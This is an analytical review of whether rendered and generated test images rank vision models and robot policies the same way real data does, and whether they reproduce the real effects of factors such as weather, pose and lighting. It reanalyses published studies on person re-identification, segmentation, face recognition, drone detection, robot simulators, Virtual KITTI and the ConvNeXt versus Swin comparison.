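The most direct evidence on rendered images comes from *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (Kang, 2022). In person re-identification, an algorithm must match a picture of someone from one surveillance camera to pictures of the same person from other cameras. Kang compared ten algorithms on three real test sets and on ClonedPerson, a dataset of rendered 3D characters wearing outfits copied from photographs. Its test set has 123,813 images of 795 characters. Kang trained each algorithm separately on five datasets, three real and two rendered, and never tested it on the dataset it was trained on.

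Kang compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of algorithms that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, had already proposed that share as a measure of how useful synthetic data is to people choosing between methods.

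The average τ was 0.870 between two real test sets and 0.866 between a real set and ClonedPerson. In both cases about 42 of the 45 pairs kept their order, so the rendered set's ranking matched a real set's about as well as another real set's did. Accuracy still differed widely, even between real sets. With one of the training sets, the algorithm that did best on ClonedPerson put the right person first in 41% of searches there, compared with 47% on one real set and 70% on another.

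Kang also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two groups of numbers could come from the same distribution, and concluded that ClonedPerson is statistically the same as a real dataset for this purpose. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. With nine τ values in one group and 12 in the other, it would have detected a difference only if the two cumulative distributions had been about 0.6 apart at some point. The nearly equal averages are better evidence, although they come from a single rendered test set. Kang suspects that the outfits copied from real people explain the agreement, but had no rendered test set without them for comparison.

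### Generated streets and generated faces

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues tested 40 segmenters on generated images. Segmenters are models that assign every pixel of an image to a category, which in a street scene might be road, car or person. All 40 were trained only on Cityscapes, a set of European street photographs. The researchers gave an image generator the layout of a Cityscapes scene and a prompt ending in a phrase such as "in fog", and it produced a new picture with the same layout. They then correlated the segmenters' scores on these pictures with their scores on real photographs of the same conditions.

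| Condition | Pearson r, default generator | Pearson r, larger generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

If the scores followed a two-dimensional bell curve, an r of 0.71 would mean that about 75% of pairs of models kept their order, and an r of 0.86 would mean about 83%. With Kang's rendered people, about 93% of pairs kept their order, though the task and models were different.

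Any such correlation should be compared with the one for ordinary photographs, because a segmenter's developers already have its score on those. For fog, scores on the ordinary Cityscapes validation photographs correlated with the real scores at an r of 0.78, and the default generator's fog did not improve on this. A physics-based simulator, which computes how fog would change a photograph, reached 0.82. At night, the ordinary photographs did less than half as well as the generated ones. The generated images were most useful where real conditions differed most from the training photographs, which is also where an auditor is most likely to lack real images.

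The correlation for India was 0.71 with one generator and 0.93 with another, and only photographs from India could have shown which generator to trust. The overall correlations also hide large differences between categories. With the default generator, the correlation for India was 0.86 for people, zero for vegetation and −0.16 for bicycles, so the generated images would not have helped someone choose a segmenter to detect cyclists there. Loiseau and colleagues point out that the weakest categories for India and night seldom appear in those conditions.

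*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 sets of generated faces with seven sets of real ones, using 24 models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The table gives each generated set's Spearman correlation with the real sets, averaged over the real sets and four measures of error.

| Generated test set | Average Spearman ρ |
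| --- | --- |
| MorphFace, Vec2Face | 0.87 each |
| Eight other sets | 0.40 to 0.77 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 |

The two best sets agreed with the real sets on how models rank about as well as the real sets agreed with each other. The strictest measure was the share of genuine pairs a model rejects when its threshold lets no impostor through. On that measure, the two sets' average agreement was 0.79 and 0.77, while the real sets' averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.78. The two worst sets were the ones designed for testing. On ControlFace10k, models that did well on real faces tended to rank low, so picking the top model there would have been worse than picking at random.

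Borsukiewicz and colleagues show that a generated test can rank face-recognition models about as well as a real one, but they needed real faces to find out which generated tests do this. Without real photographs, a tester choosing at random from the 12 generated sets would have had a one in six chance of picking one of the best two.

### Two drone tests with opposite results

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* includes one test in which the ranking of models carried over between synthetic and real images, and a second in which the best detector on real drone images came last on synthetic ones. In the first, Zhi, Du and colleagues asked four systems that follow written instructions to find debris on roads. They used 76 real drone photographs and 200 synthetic pictures, which an image generator made by adding debris to drone photographs. The debris test is scored by F1, which combines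 missed objects and false alarms into one number. The second test is scored by average precision, which also counts both but summarizes performance over many thresholds. Both scores are given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Model | Real | Generated | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 | −7.5 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 | −9.9 |
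| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 | −12.3 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 | −20.5 |
| People and vehicles | Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | +5.92 |
| People and vehicles | RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | +19.99 |
| People and vehicles | YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | +12.38 |
| People and vehicles | YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | +12.98 |

For road debris, the models rank in the same order in both columns. To test how much of this could be chance, Zhi and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from each image set and recalculated every lead each time. This gave each pair of models a 95% interval for the lead on real images and another for the lead on generated images. They call a pair *preserved* if both intervals exclude zero and put the same model ahead, *reversed* if both exclude zero but put different models ahead, and *unresolved* if either includes zero.

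Gemini's lead over each of the other three systems was preserved. The three comparisons among those other systems were unresolved, and none was reversed. On the photographs, Gemini leads by at least 20 points, while the other three are within 7.5 points of one another, and 76 photographs are too few to measure differences that small. More of the uncertainty probably comes from the photographs than from the generated images, because the generated set is larger and the same three systems score further apart on it. The unresolved pairs are therefore not evidence against the generated images, since another 76 photographs might also have put those three systems in a different order. When Zhi and colleagues randomly cut the generated set to 76 images, Gemini ranked first in every draw, but all four systems kept their order in only 71% of draws.

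The ranking also carried over because the generated images most hurt Rex-Omni, which was already last on the photographs. Its false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image, while no other system's rose by more than about two. Rex-Omni lost 8.2 points more than LocateAnything, which widened the gap between them without changing their order. If Rex-Omni had been five points ahead of LocateAnything on the photographs, the same loss would have put it behind.

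In the second test, on people and vehicles, three of the six pairs of detectors change order, and all three involve Faster R-CNN. Zhi and colleagues calculated no intervals here, so the three verdicts don't apply and some of the changes might be chance. Spearman's ρ for the four detectors is −0.2. Still, somebody who chose RF-DETR because of the generated images would have lost only 1.3 points on the real ones.

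A small set of real images can also be unreliable for choosing between models. *Synthetic Data as Validation* (2023) added artificial tumours to scans of healthy patients and used the scans to choose between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints chosen this way tended to do well on new patients' scans, including scans from other sources. Checkpoints chosen in the usual way, using real tumours, did not always do well on them.

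### Picking the better of two robot policies

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images into movements. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the policy that does better in a simulator also does better on a real robot. The simulator's errors can come from its physics as well as its images. They filmed three workspaces and rebuilt each with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. They had two policies for each of three tasks (moving a cup, a roll of tape or a pen) and ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 80 times in the simulator.

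The policy that did better in reality also ranked higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons, although the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 2% of the time, but that figure assumes the comparisons were independent, and for each task the same two policies were compared in all three workspaces. In the one comparison the simulator got wrong, the policies nearly tied in reality, succeeding in 8 and 7 of 20 trials, but their simulated success rates were 37.5% and 74%, respectively.

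Nishizawa and colleagues then degraded the rebuilt scenes while keeping the physics and the objects the same. The policies take their input from wide-angle cameras on the robot's wrists, which capture much of the room.

| Change to the scene | Right choices out of 9 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8 |
| Warped table surface | 8 |
| Hole in the ceiling (two sizes) | 7 |
| Blobs floating above the table (three heights) | 7 |
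| Rebuilt from the central part of each video frame | 8 |
| The same, without a continuous 30% of the frames | 7 |
| The same, without a random 30% of the frames | 6 |

The additional error from the holes and floating blobs was always in the same comparison, between two policies moving the tape in the third workspace. In the undamaged simulator the two had nearly tied, with 15 and 14 successes in 80 trials. After the smaller ceiling hole was added, the counts were 1 and 9, a statistically significant lead for the policy that had done worse on the real robot. Although the hole was far from the task, it produced a wrong ranking that more simulated trials would not have corrected.

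The damage could also weaken a comparison without reversing it. With the larger ceiling hole, four comparisons were no longer statistically significant. In one of them, the pen task in the first workspace, the lead shrank from 25 successes against 1 to 7 against 4.

### The spread of the panel

Many of these reversals happened between models that performed similarly on real images. A correlation therefore depends on which models the tester chose to compare, as well as on the artificial images.

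Suppose that real scores vary across the panel of models with standard deviation s, and that the model-specific part of the gap varies independently with standard deviation σ. If nothing else separates the two sets of scores, the expected Pearson correlation is

r = 1 / √(1 + (σ/s)²).

If the gaps are normally distributed, the rendered images rank two models correctly with probability Φ(D / (σ√2)), where D is the real lead and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability doesn't depend on s. When σ is 5 points and two models in the panel are 3 points apart, it is about 66%.

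| Spread of real scores, s | Correlation, r | Chance that the pair is in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points | 0.95 | 66% |
| 5 points | 0.71 | 66% |
| 2 points | 0.37 | 66% |

Adding some very good and very bad models can raise the correlation between scores on rendered and real images from 0.37 to 0.95, but it doesn't make the rendered test more reliable for choosing between two models with close scores. For two models 10 points apart, the chance that their ranking carries over to real images is 92%.

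This effect could explain most of the contrast between the two drone tests. The changes in the table above have a standard deviation of 5.7 points for road debris and 5.8 for people and vehicles, so the model-specific gaps were about the same size in both tests. But the real scores had a standard deviation of 12.1 points in the first test and only 0.9 in the second. The second ranking could therefore have failed to carry over even if its images had been no worse than the first test's. This evidence is only suggestive, because each test had just four models and the two tests measured accuracy differently.

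The face study shows the same problem more clearly. For SynMulti-PIE, the Pearson correlation on one common error measure averaged 0.85, but the Spearman correlation averaged −0.10. A few models that are much worse than the rest on every test can produce this pattern, because the large gap raises the Pearson correlation even when the other models rank differently from test to test. At least one model in the panel was clearly weaker on real faces than the others shown beside it, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues didn't recalculate the correlations without the weak models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

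Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar warned that including several versions of one method can bias the share of correctly ordered pairs, because one mistake about the method then counts many times. Eight of the 40 segmenters that Loiseau and colleagues tested are versions of a single design, SegFormer, so the 40 provide less evidence than 40 unrelated models would.

### Models that have already seen synthetic images

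Each of Kang's rankings compares ten algorithms trained on the same dataset. The published scores also allow comparisons that Kang doesn't make, between algorithms trained on different datasets. For example, the versions trained on RandPerson, a set of rendered people, can be compared with those trained on MSMT17, a set of photographs. The table counts how many pairs were in the same order on ClonedPerson as on Market-1501, one of the real test sets.

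| What the two algorithms learned from | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- |
| Both from rendered people | 45 of 45 |
| Both from photographs | 41 of 45 |
| One from each | 47 of 100 |

The rendered test predicted very well which of two algorithms would do better on real images when both had the same training data, but it did no better than chance when one had been trained on renders and the other on photographs. All ten algorithms scored 16 to 22 points higher on ClonedPerson, the rendered test set, after training on RandPerson, which is rendered, than after training on MSMT17, which consists of photographs. On the real test set, nine of the ten scored lower after training on RandPerson. If RandPerson were simply the better training set, the algorithms trained on it should have scored higher on photographs too.

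RandPerson and ClonedPerson share two creators, so the algorithms might have learned the quirks of one production method. That can't be the whole explanation, because UnrealPerson, a rendered dataset from a third group, also gave all ten algorithms higher scores on ClonedPerson than MSMT17 did, by 1 to 14 points. On the real test set, it gave higher scores than MSMT17 for only four of them. Kang concludes that researchers could use rendered people for both training and testing and do without surveillance photographs. That might work for choosing among algorithms trained on the same data, but it would be a bad way to choose the training data.

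Of the possible causes of a wrong ranking, this one has the best support, though only from one task. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) provides related evidence from outside vision, explaining that an estimate of a model's error is biased if the training and test data come from the same generator. The face study may have the same problem, because seven of its 24 models were trained only on generated faces, and some of their training datasets, such as IDiff-Face and HyperFace, were also used as tests. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report correlations only for all 24 models together, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

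### Object sizes, and how real the images look

The generated drone images for the second test clearly had too few small objects in most kinds of scene. Zhi and colleagues compared them with real drone photographs of the same five kinds of scene, such as illegal parking and water rescue. They counted an object as small if it was in the size range of the smallest quarter of real objects. In three of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or less of the generated objects were that small. Pedestrians were also missing from the generated illegal-parking images, though they appeared in 81% of the real ones.

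This established mismatch in object size may explain the reversal, since a detector that is good at finding tiny objects gains little from that skill on images with hardly any. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that it does, because the photographs in this comparison are not the ones used to rank the detectors, and nobody changed the object sizes while keeping everything else the same. A simple check would be to score the four detectors again on only the larger objects in the real photographs. If RF-DETR then overtook Faster R-CNN, object size would be a good explanation.

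Scores can differ between real and generated images even when the images contain similar numbers of objects. The real and generated road-debris images had almost the same density, about 5.5 objects per image, but Rex-Omni produced five times as many false alarms on the generated ones.

More realistic images do not always give more reliable rankings. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers and then compares the statistics of two image sets. A smaller distance means a closer match. The face datasets with extremely large distances all gave poor rankings, but CemiFace was closer to the real faces than either MorphFace or Vec2Face and gave a less reliable ranking than either. Similarly, the physics-based fog simulator was further from real fog than the default generator by this measure, but it predicted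 the segmenters' scores better.

Nishizawa and colleagues tested whether five image-quality scores could predict when their simulator would pick the wrong policy. The best score was right in 32 of 45 cases, whereas always predicting a correct pick would have been right in 35.

The distance between artificial and real images gives a mathematical guarantee about the ranking of models, but a weak one. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between two sources of images in the probability of any one kind of image. A model's accuracy can't differ between the two sources by more than d, so a model that leads by more than 2d on artificial images is certain to lead on real ones. Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues used this distance in *Synthetic Data for Model Selection* (2023) to limit the error in comparing two classifiers. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of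 Labeled Validation Data* (2023) applies the idea to artificial examples of defects and other anomalies. The examples were useful for choosing between models, but the limit was too loose in every setting to explain why. It has to hold for the worst pair of models anyone could build, while the two models an auditor compares usually make many of the same mistakes.

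## Whether the effect of a factor carries over

A ranking helps people choose a model, but the model's users also want to know what makes it fail. A rendered test can show this by changing one factor at a time. The auditor can draw four kinds of conclusion from the result, listed here from weakest to strongest.

- Sign: top views lower accuracy.
- Order: top views cost more accuracy than dim light.
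- Relative sensitivity: top views cost model A more than they cost model B.
- Size: top views cost model A 20 points.

If the rendering gap is the same size in the reference scene and the changed scene, it cancels out of all four conclusions. They can be wrong only if the two gaps differ. Even a small difference can be enough to make a conclusion about relative sensitivity wrong, because two models' real losses are often only a few points apart.

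Checking any of these conclusions requires real results from both scenes, and such checks are uncommon. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other equipment, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in a simulator transfers.

### Streets rebuilt in a game engine

In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five videos from KITTI in Unity, a commercial game engine. KITTI is a collection of videos filmed from a car in Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in sunshine. The researchers used laser and GPS records to position the cars and the camera, and placed the trees and buildings by hand. They named the result Virtual KITTI and called each rebuilt video a clone.

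They then ran two trackers, DP-MCF and MDP, on the real videos and their clones. A tracker follows each car from frame to frame, and both used the same car detector, trained on real photographs. The main score, tracking accuracy, falls with every missed car, false alarm and mix-up between two cars. DP-MCF averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones, and MDP averaged 85.9% and 86.0%. For either tracker, accuracy on a real video and its clone never differed by more than 1.5 points.

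The match is less impressive than it looks, because Gaidon and colleagues tuned the trackers separately for each pair of real and cloned videos, choosing settings that gave similar scores on both as well as high accuracy. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) repeated the procedure with an old and a new version of the clones. On the first street, DP-MCF scored 86.3% on the real video with the settings tuned for the old clone and 89.9% with those tuned for the new one. Each time, the clone's score was within a point of the real one. The change in settings therefore moved the real score by 3.6 points, several times the difference between the real video and its clone.

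Gaidon and colleagues next changed the clones by turning the camera 15 degrees to either side, simulating morning, sunset and overcast light, and adding fog and rain. Every change lowered both trackers' accuracy, by from 2.0 points (DP-MCF under an overcast sky) to 57.4 points (MDP in fog).

None of these losses could be checked against real images, because nobody had filmed the same streets and cars in fog. The clones test the gap between real and rendered images only in the reference scene. The fog came from a formula, and the rain was a simple particle effect that left out drops on the camera lens. If those drops cause most of the loss in real rain, the rendered rain would give the wrong result, and a perfect match in sunshine would not reveal the error.

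Gaidon and colleagues argue that because the trackers behave alike on the videos and their clones, similar causes probably have similar effects in both worlds. Their results support this a little. The five streets differ in difficulty by about 10 points for MDP, and their order is the same on the clones as on the real videos. But these are differences between sunny streets, and the clones took much of what distinguishes those streets, such as the number and position of the cars, from laser records, which could not supply the effects of fog in the same way.

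### What an engine upgrade changed

Cabon and colleagues moved the same five streets to a newer version of Unity with better lighting and materials, but kept the geometry and the cars' paths the same. They also replaced the car detector with a newer one and ran it, with DP-MCF, on both versions of the streets. The table shows the points of tracking accuracy lost with each change, next to the losses from 2016.

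| Change | 2016 test | Old engine, newer detector | New engine, newer detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 45.2 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Rain | 7.8 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| Sunset | 6.8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Morning | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Overcast | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Camera 15° to the right | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Camera 15° to the left | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Each of the seven effects has the same sign in the last two columns, but the sizes differ. With the new engine, the loss at sunset fell by two thirds and the loss under an overcast sky fell almost to zero. The loss in rain fell by nearly half, and the loss in fog grew.

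Better rendering may not explain the difference. Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions implement the changes very differently, so the new sunset may just be milder. They also tuned the tracker separately for each version. Either way, a rendered sunset is a group of settings that somebody chose, and without video of a real sunset, someone reading an audit can't tell whether 7.5 or 2.5 points is closer to the real effect.

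The first two columns both use the old engine, and the largest known difference between them is the detector. With the change of detector, the loss in rain rose from 7.8 to 29.8 points, while the loss from turning the camera left fell from 8.1 to 0.5. So it would be a mistake to quote either rain figure as the effect of rain on car tracking in general.

Fog, rain and sunset were the three most harmful changes with both engines, but the order below them changed. With the old engine, all three kinds of light did more harm than a 15-degree turn of the camera. With the new one, morning and overcast light did less. After the upgrade, an auditor could have kept a warning about fog but would have had to reverse a claim that morning light matters more than the camera's angle.

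A factor's effect can even change sign between rendered and real images. Cabon and colleagues also tested a pre-trained network that estimates distances from a single camera. These are its average relative errors on the second street, where lower is better.

| Version | Clone | Overcast | Sunset | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old engine | 15.7% | 18.7% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| New engine | 22.6% | 16.9% | 16.2% | 21.6% |

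All three changes made the estimates worse with the old engine and better with the new one. The first column probably explains why. The error on the real video was 10.8%, so the new clone, though more photorealistic, was a worse match for this network than the old one. Every effect is measured relative to the clone, so if the clone is unusually hard for the network, almost any change to it will seem to help. On this street, six of the nine changes that Cabon and colleagues tried lowered the error.

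On the first street, both clones were within 1.4 points of the real video, and all three lighting changes raised the error with both engines. Two streets can't establish a rule, but they suggest a check that an auditor can make without photographs. If several unrelated changes all seem to improve a model's results, something may be wrong with the reference scene.

### Which change does the most harm

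It is easier to change a real tabletop than the weather, so the best evidence on the order of effects comes from robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares five robot policies on nine tasks, using 1,115 trials on a real robot arm and 11,800 in three simulators, REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER. The researchers tested four kinds of change:

- vision, which covers blur, contrast and light;
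- language, meaning a reworded instruction;
- layout, meaning objects in different places;
- behaviour, meaning an object that the policy has not handled before.

To compare the four, they calculate a normalised sensitivity. If S(d) is a policy's success rate under change d, its sensitivity to that change is

I(d) = (max S − S(d)) / (max S − min S),

where the maximum and minimum run over the four changes. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 60% of trials after visual changes, 50% after rewording, 30% after a change of layout and 20% with unseen objects. Its sensitivities are then 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. These are the real averages over the five policies:

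| Tested in | Vision | Language | Layout | Unseen objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real world | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

In REALM, as in the real world, visual changes do the least harm, followed by changes to language, layout and then unseen objects. In VLA-Arena, layout changes do the most harm and unseen objects are fairly mild, so a developer who had only that simulator would have worked on the wrong problem. SIMPLER has no test with unseen objects. Of the other three changes, layout is correctly the most harmful, but visual changes do more harm than language changes, which is the reverse of the real order.

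The matching profiles show that REALM reproduced the order of the effects and, roughly, their spacing. They are no evidence about sign or size, because the formula leaves out the unchanged scene. A policy that loses 10, 20, 30 and 40 points to the four changes has the same profile as one that loses 1, 2, 3 and 4. A sensitivity of 0 means only that a change was the least harmful of the four, so a change that helped could also score 0.

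The order also depends on how the tester defines each change. REALM's original layout test moved only the objects around the one the robot had to pick up. The researchers thought this was closer to background noise than to a change of layout, so they moved the target object as well. This was sensible, but layout might have ranked differently without it.

The same is true of vision. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator, ranks 15 changes in it by their effect on three policies. Extra objects in the scene had the third-largest effect and a shifted camera the eighth, while lighting came second to last and blur and contrast came last. The comparison with real trials therefore covered only the mildest visual changes, and it does not show that robots cope well with visual changes in general, such as a slightly shifted camera.

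For this ranking, Sedlacek and colleagues measured an effect by the root-mean-square change in how far the policies got with their tasks, which ignores whether progress rose or fell. If a shifted camera raised progress by 20 points on one task and lowered it by 20 on another, the average effect would be zero, but the root-mean-square effect would be 20. Shifting the camera did sometimes improve the results of their two stronger policies, so the size of an effect in this ranking can reflect improvements as well as harm.

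They also checked REALM against a real robot in nearly 800 pairs of runs and found high correlations under each of five changes. Those correlations compare how well the policies performed after a change, not how much the change reduced their performance. If some tasks are hard and others easy both in simulation and on the real robot, the correlation will be high even if the simulator gets the effect of the change wrong.

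Another check used generated video instead of a simulator with a physics engine. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after each movement. They used an image-editing model to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle to the opening picture. They then recreated the altered scenes on a real table as closely as they could, which gave them real results for the changed scenes that Virtual KITTI lacked.

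For their best policy, soft toys were predicted from the generated videos to do the least harm, the cloth more, and a new object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change, although the predicted rates were too low. The researchers describe the order as accurate, but their measure of costly ranking errors was 0.06 rather than zero, so at least one pair was tied or in the wrong order. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

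Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, compared many more changes, all of one type. They added small circles of noise to a wheeled rover's camera images, searching for circles that would push its steering off course, and tried a selection of them on the physical rover. The time until the rover failed had a correlation of 0.617 between simulation and reality, so the simulator was only a moderate guide to which patterns were worst. It was better at finding patterns that did some harm, as 95% of the failures it predicted also happened on the physical rover. But it missed a third of the physical failures, so a finding of "no effect" was much less reliable than a finding of harm.

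### Which policy suffers more

*A Practical Recipe* also compares the order of the five policies under each kind of change. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each simulator and the real robot.

| Simulator | Vision | Language | Layout | Unseen objects | Average | Average cost of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.0 points |
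| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 6.0 points |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | not tested | 0.40 | 12.8 points |

The last column is the mean maximum rank violation, which Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER. It weights each swap between two policies by how much their real performance differs, so a swap between two equally good policies adds nothing.

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly after a change of language but no better than chance after a visual change. Accurate rankings under one kind of change therefore don't guarantee accurate rankings under another.

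The real rankings are themselves uncertain. The researchers ran five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, or about 45 for each policy and change. With 45 trials and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is around 7 percentage points. Repeating the real trials could remove some of the disagreements and produce new ones.

Doing well after a change is also different from being insensitive to it. In REALM, the five policies ranked in the same order under visual changes, rewording and unseen objects, and only two adjacent policies swapped places under changes of layout. On the real robot, the order varied more. GR00T N1.7 ranked first after visual changes, second with unseen objects, third after changes of layout and fourth after rewording, whereas in REALM it was second every time. The simulated rankings seem to reflect which policies are good in general but not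 which changes each one has trouble with, although some of the variation on the real robot may be chance.

Across all 20 sensitivities (five policies, four changes), REALM's had a Spearman correlation of 0.924 with the real ones. This supports the claim about the order of the effects, but it is little evidence of how the policies differ. In the averages, every policy had a sensitivity of exactly 1 to unseen objects, both in REALM and in reality, and nearly all had a sensitivity of 0 to visual changes. Half of the 20 pairs therefore agree almost perfectly because all the policies share the same best and worst conditions.

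Training the policies briefly in REALM before testing them there brought the simulated results closer to the real ones. The average correlation between the simulated and real rankings of policies rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no training, perhaps because the policies had adapted so closely to the simulator that some of the changes no longer affected them. The right amount could be identified only by comparing the results with real trials.

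In the Virtual KITTI test, the tracker MDP lost more accuracy than DP-MCF in five of seven conditions, not in all of them as Gaidon and colleagues write. It lost 12.2 points more in fog, but half a point less at sunset and 3.6 points less when the camera turned left. Given how much the losses changed with the detector or the engine, only the difference in fog looks large enough to take seriously, and there is no real-image result to compare it with either.

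### Two network designs in a rendered kitchen

Ruiz and colleagues compared the sensitivity of two families of image classifiers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while Swin is a transformer, which weighs patches of the image against one another. The researchers tested five pairs of models, each matched in size and training data, on 272,000 renders of 92 objects in a kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting.

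The models scored between 81.2% and 86.6% on ImageNet but only 21.1% to 43.1% on the renders, which include many difficult views. ConvNeXt scored higher on the renders in all five pairs, by 0.8 to 6.8 points, though the two models in each pair were within 0.9 points of each other on ImageNet. ConvNeXt may handle odd views better, or it may just handle renders better.

To separate the two, Ruiz and colleagues measure what share of a model's correct answers in an easy reference view stay correct after the change. They call this share the *proportion of correct conserved predictions*. They count an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses, because the objects stand on a table and "dining table" is itself an ImageNet category.

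They report three main differences.

- Pose: when the camera moved from 45 degrees to directly overhead, every ConvNeXt conserved more correct answers than its partner. The best one kept about 73%. ConvNeXt was also ahead on average when the object turned or the camera circled it.
- Scale: ConvNeXt was far ahead on small objects in three of the five pairs. In the other two the models were about equal, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects.
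- Occlusion: Swin did slightly better when something stood in front of the object, most clearly when it hid the object as much as possible.

One of the measure's two weaknesses is that each model is scored only on the objects it recognised in the reference view. Suppose a test has 60 easy objects and 40 hard ones, and two models are equally robust: after the change, each still recognises 90% of the easy objects it had right and 40% of the hard ones. If the first model gets all 100 right in the reference view, it still recognises 54 + 16 = 70 of them, or 70%. If the second gets only the easy ones right, it still recognises 54 of 60, or 90%. The second model looks much more robust because its score leaves out the hard objects, which it failed to recognise in the reference view. Scoring both models only on objects that both recognise in the reference view would avoid this.

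This weakness probably does not explain ConvNeXt's lead on pose. In the scale test's full-size reference view, the largest ConvNeXt was right 93.8% of the time and the largest Swin 90.5%. If that is typical, ConvNeXt's selection contains slightly more borderline objects, which should put it at a disadvantage.

The other, more serious weakness is that a rendering gap that grows as the view changes still affects the result. If the tops of the meshes are cruder than their sides, and crude meshes cause more errors in Swin than in ConvNeXt, Swin will lose more correct answers in views from above for reasons unrelated to real top views. Ruiz and colleagues trained both networks further on the simulated objects in the reference pose, then turned the objects again, and ConvNeXt still did better. This makes general unfamiliarity with the renders a less likely explanation, but the extra training covered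 only the reference pose, so a gap that appears at other angles could remain.

### Checks on photographs

Only the finding on occlusion was compared with real images in the same study. Ruiz and colleagues blanked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and found that Swin was slightly more robust than ConvNeXt when less than half of the image was missing, and much more robust when more was missing. Swin was also more robust in the renders. But they describe missing patches as an unrealistic stand-in for an object that blocks the view, so the two tests used different kinds of occlusion.

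The difference in the renders is also small. In a supplementary test, a newer version, Swin V2, responded to occlusion almost exactly as Swin did, yet Ruiz and colleagues conclude that it is less robust than ConvNeXt. All three models must be close to level if Swin is slightly better than ConvNeXt and Swin V2 is slightly worse. These renders are therefore weak evidence that transformers in general handle occlusion better.

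Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, later compared ConvNeXt with ViT, an earlier transformer design than Swin, on both photographs and renders. Their two main models each scored 85.5% on ImageNet. For the photographs, they used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked ImageNet pictures for 16 factors such as pose, texture and darkness, and they calculated

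error ratio = (error rate on photographs with the factor) / (error rate on all photographs).

ConvNeXt and ViT had similar ratios for every factor except unusual style and a person blocking the object. On PUG-ImageNet, a set of renders that varies pose, size, texture and other factors, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT for nearly every factor. Someone with only the renders might have concluded that ConvNeXt was less sensitive to almost all of them.

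The two results are compatible because they use different measures. The error ratio compares a model with its own overall performance, while plain accuracy on renders includes any general advantage on rendered images. ConvNeXt seems to have such an advantage, since it also led in all five pairs in the rendered kitchen. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports results that fit this explanation. At the two model sizes compared there, ConvNeXt beat Swin by 0.9 and 2.6 points on difficult photographs, but by 4.7 to 5.9 points on artworks and sketches. If ConvNeXt is better with images that are not ordinary photographs, it will lead on renders whichever factor the tester varies.

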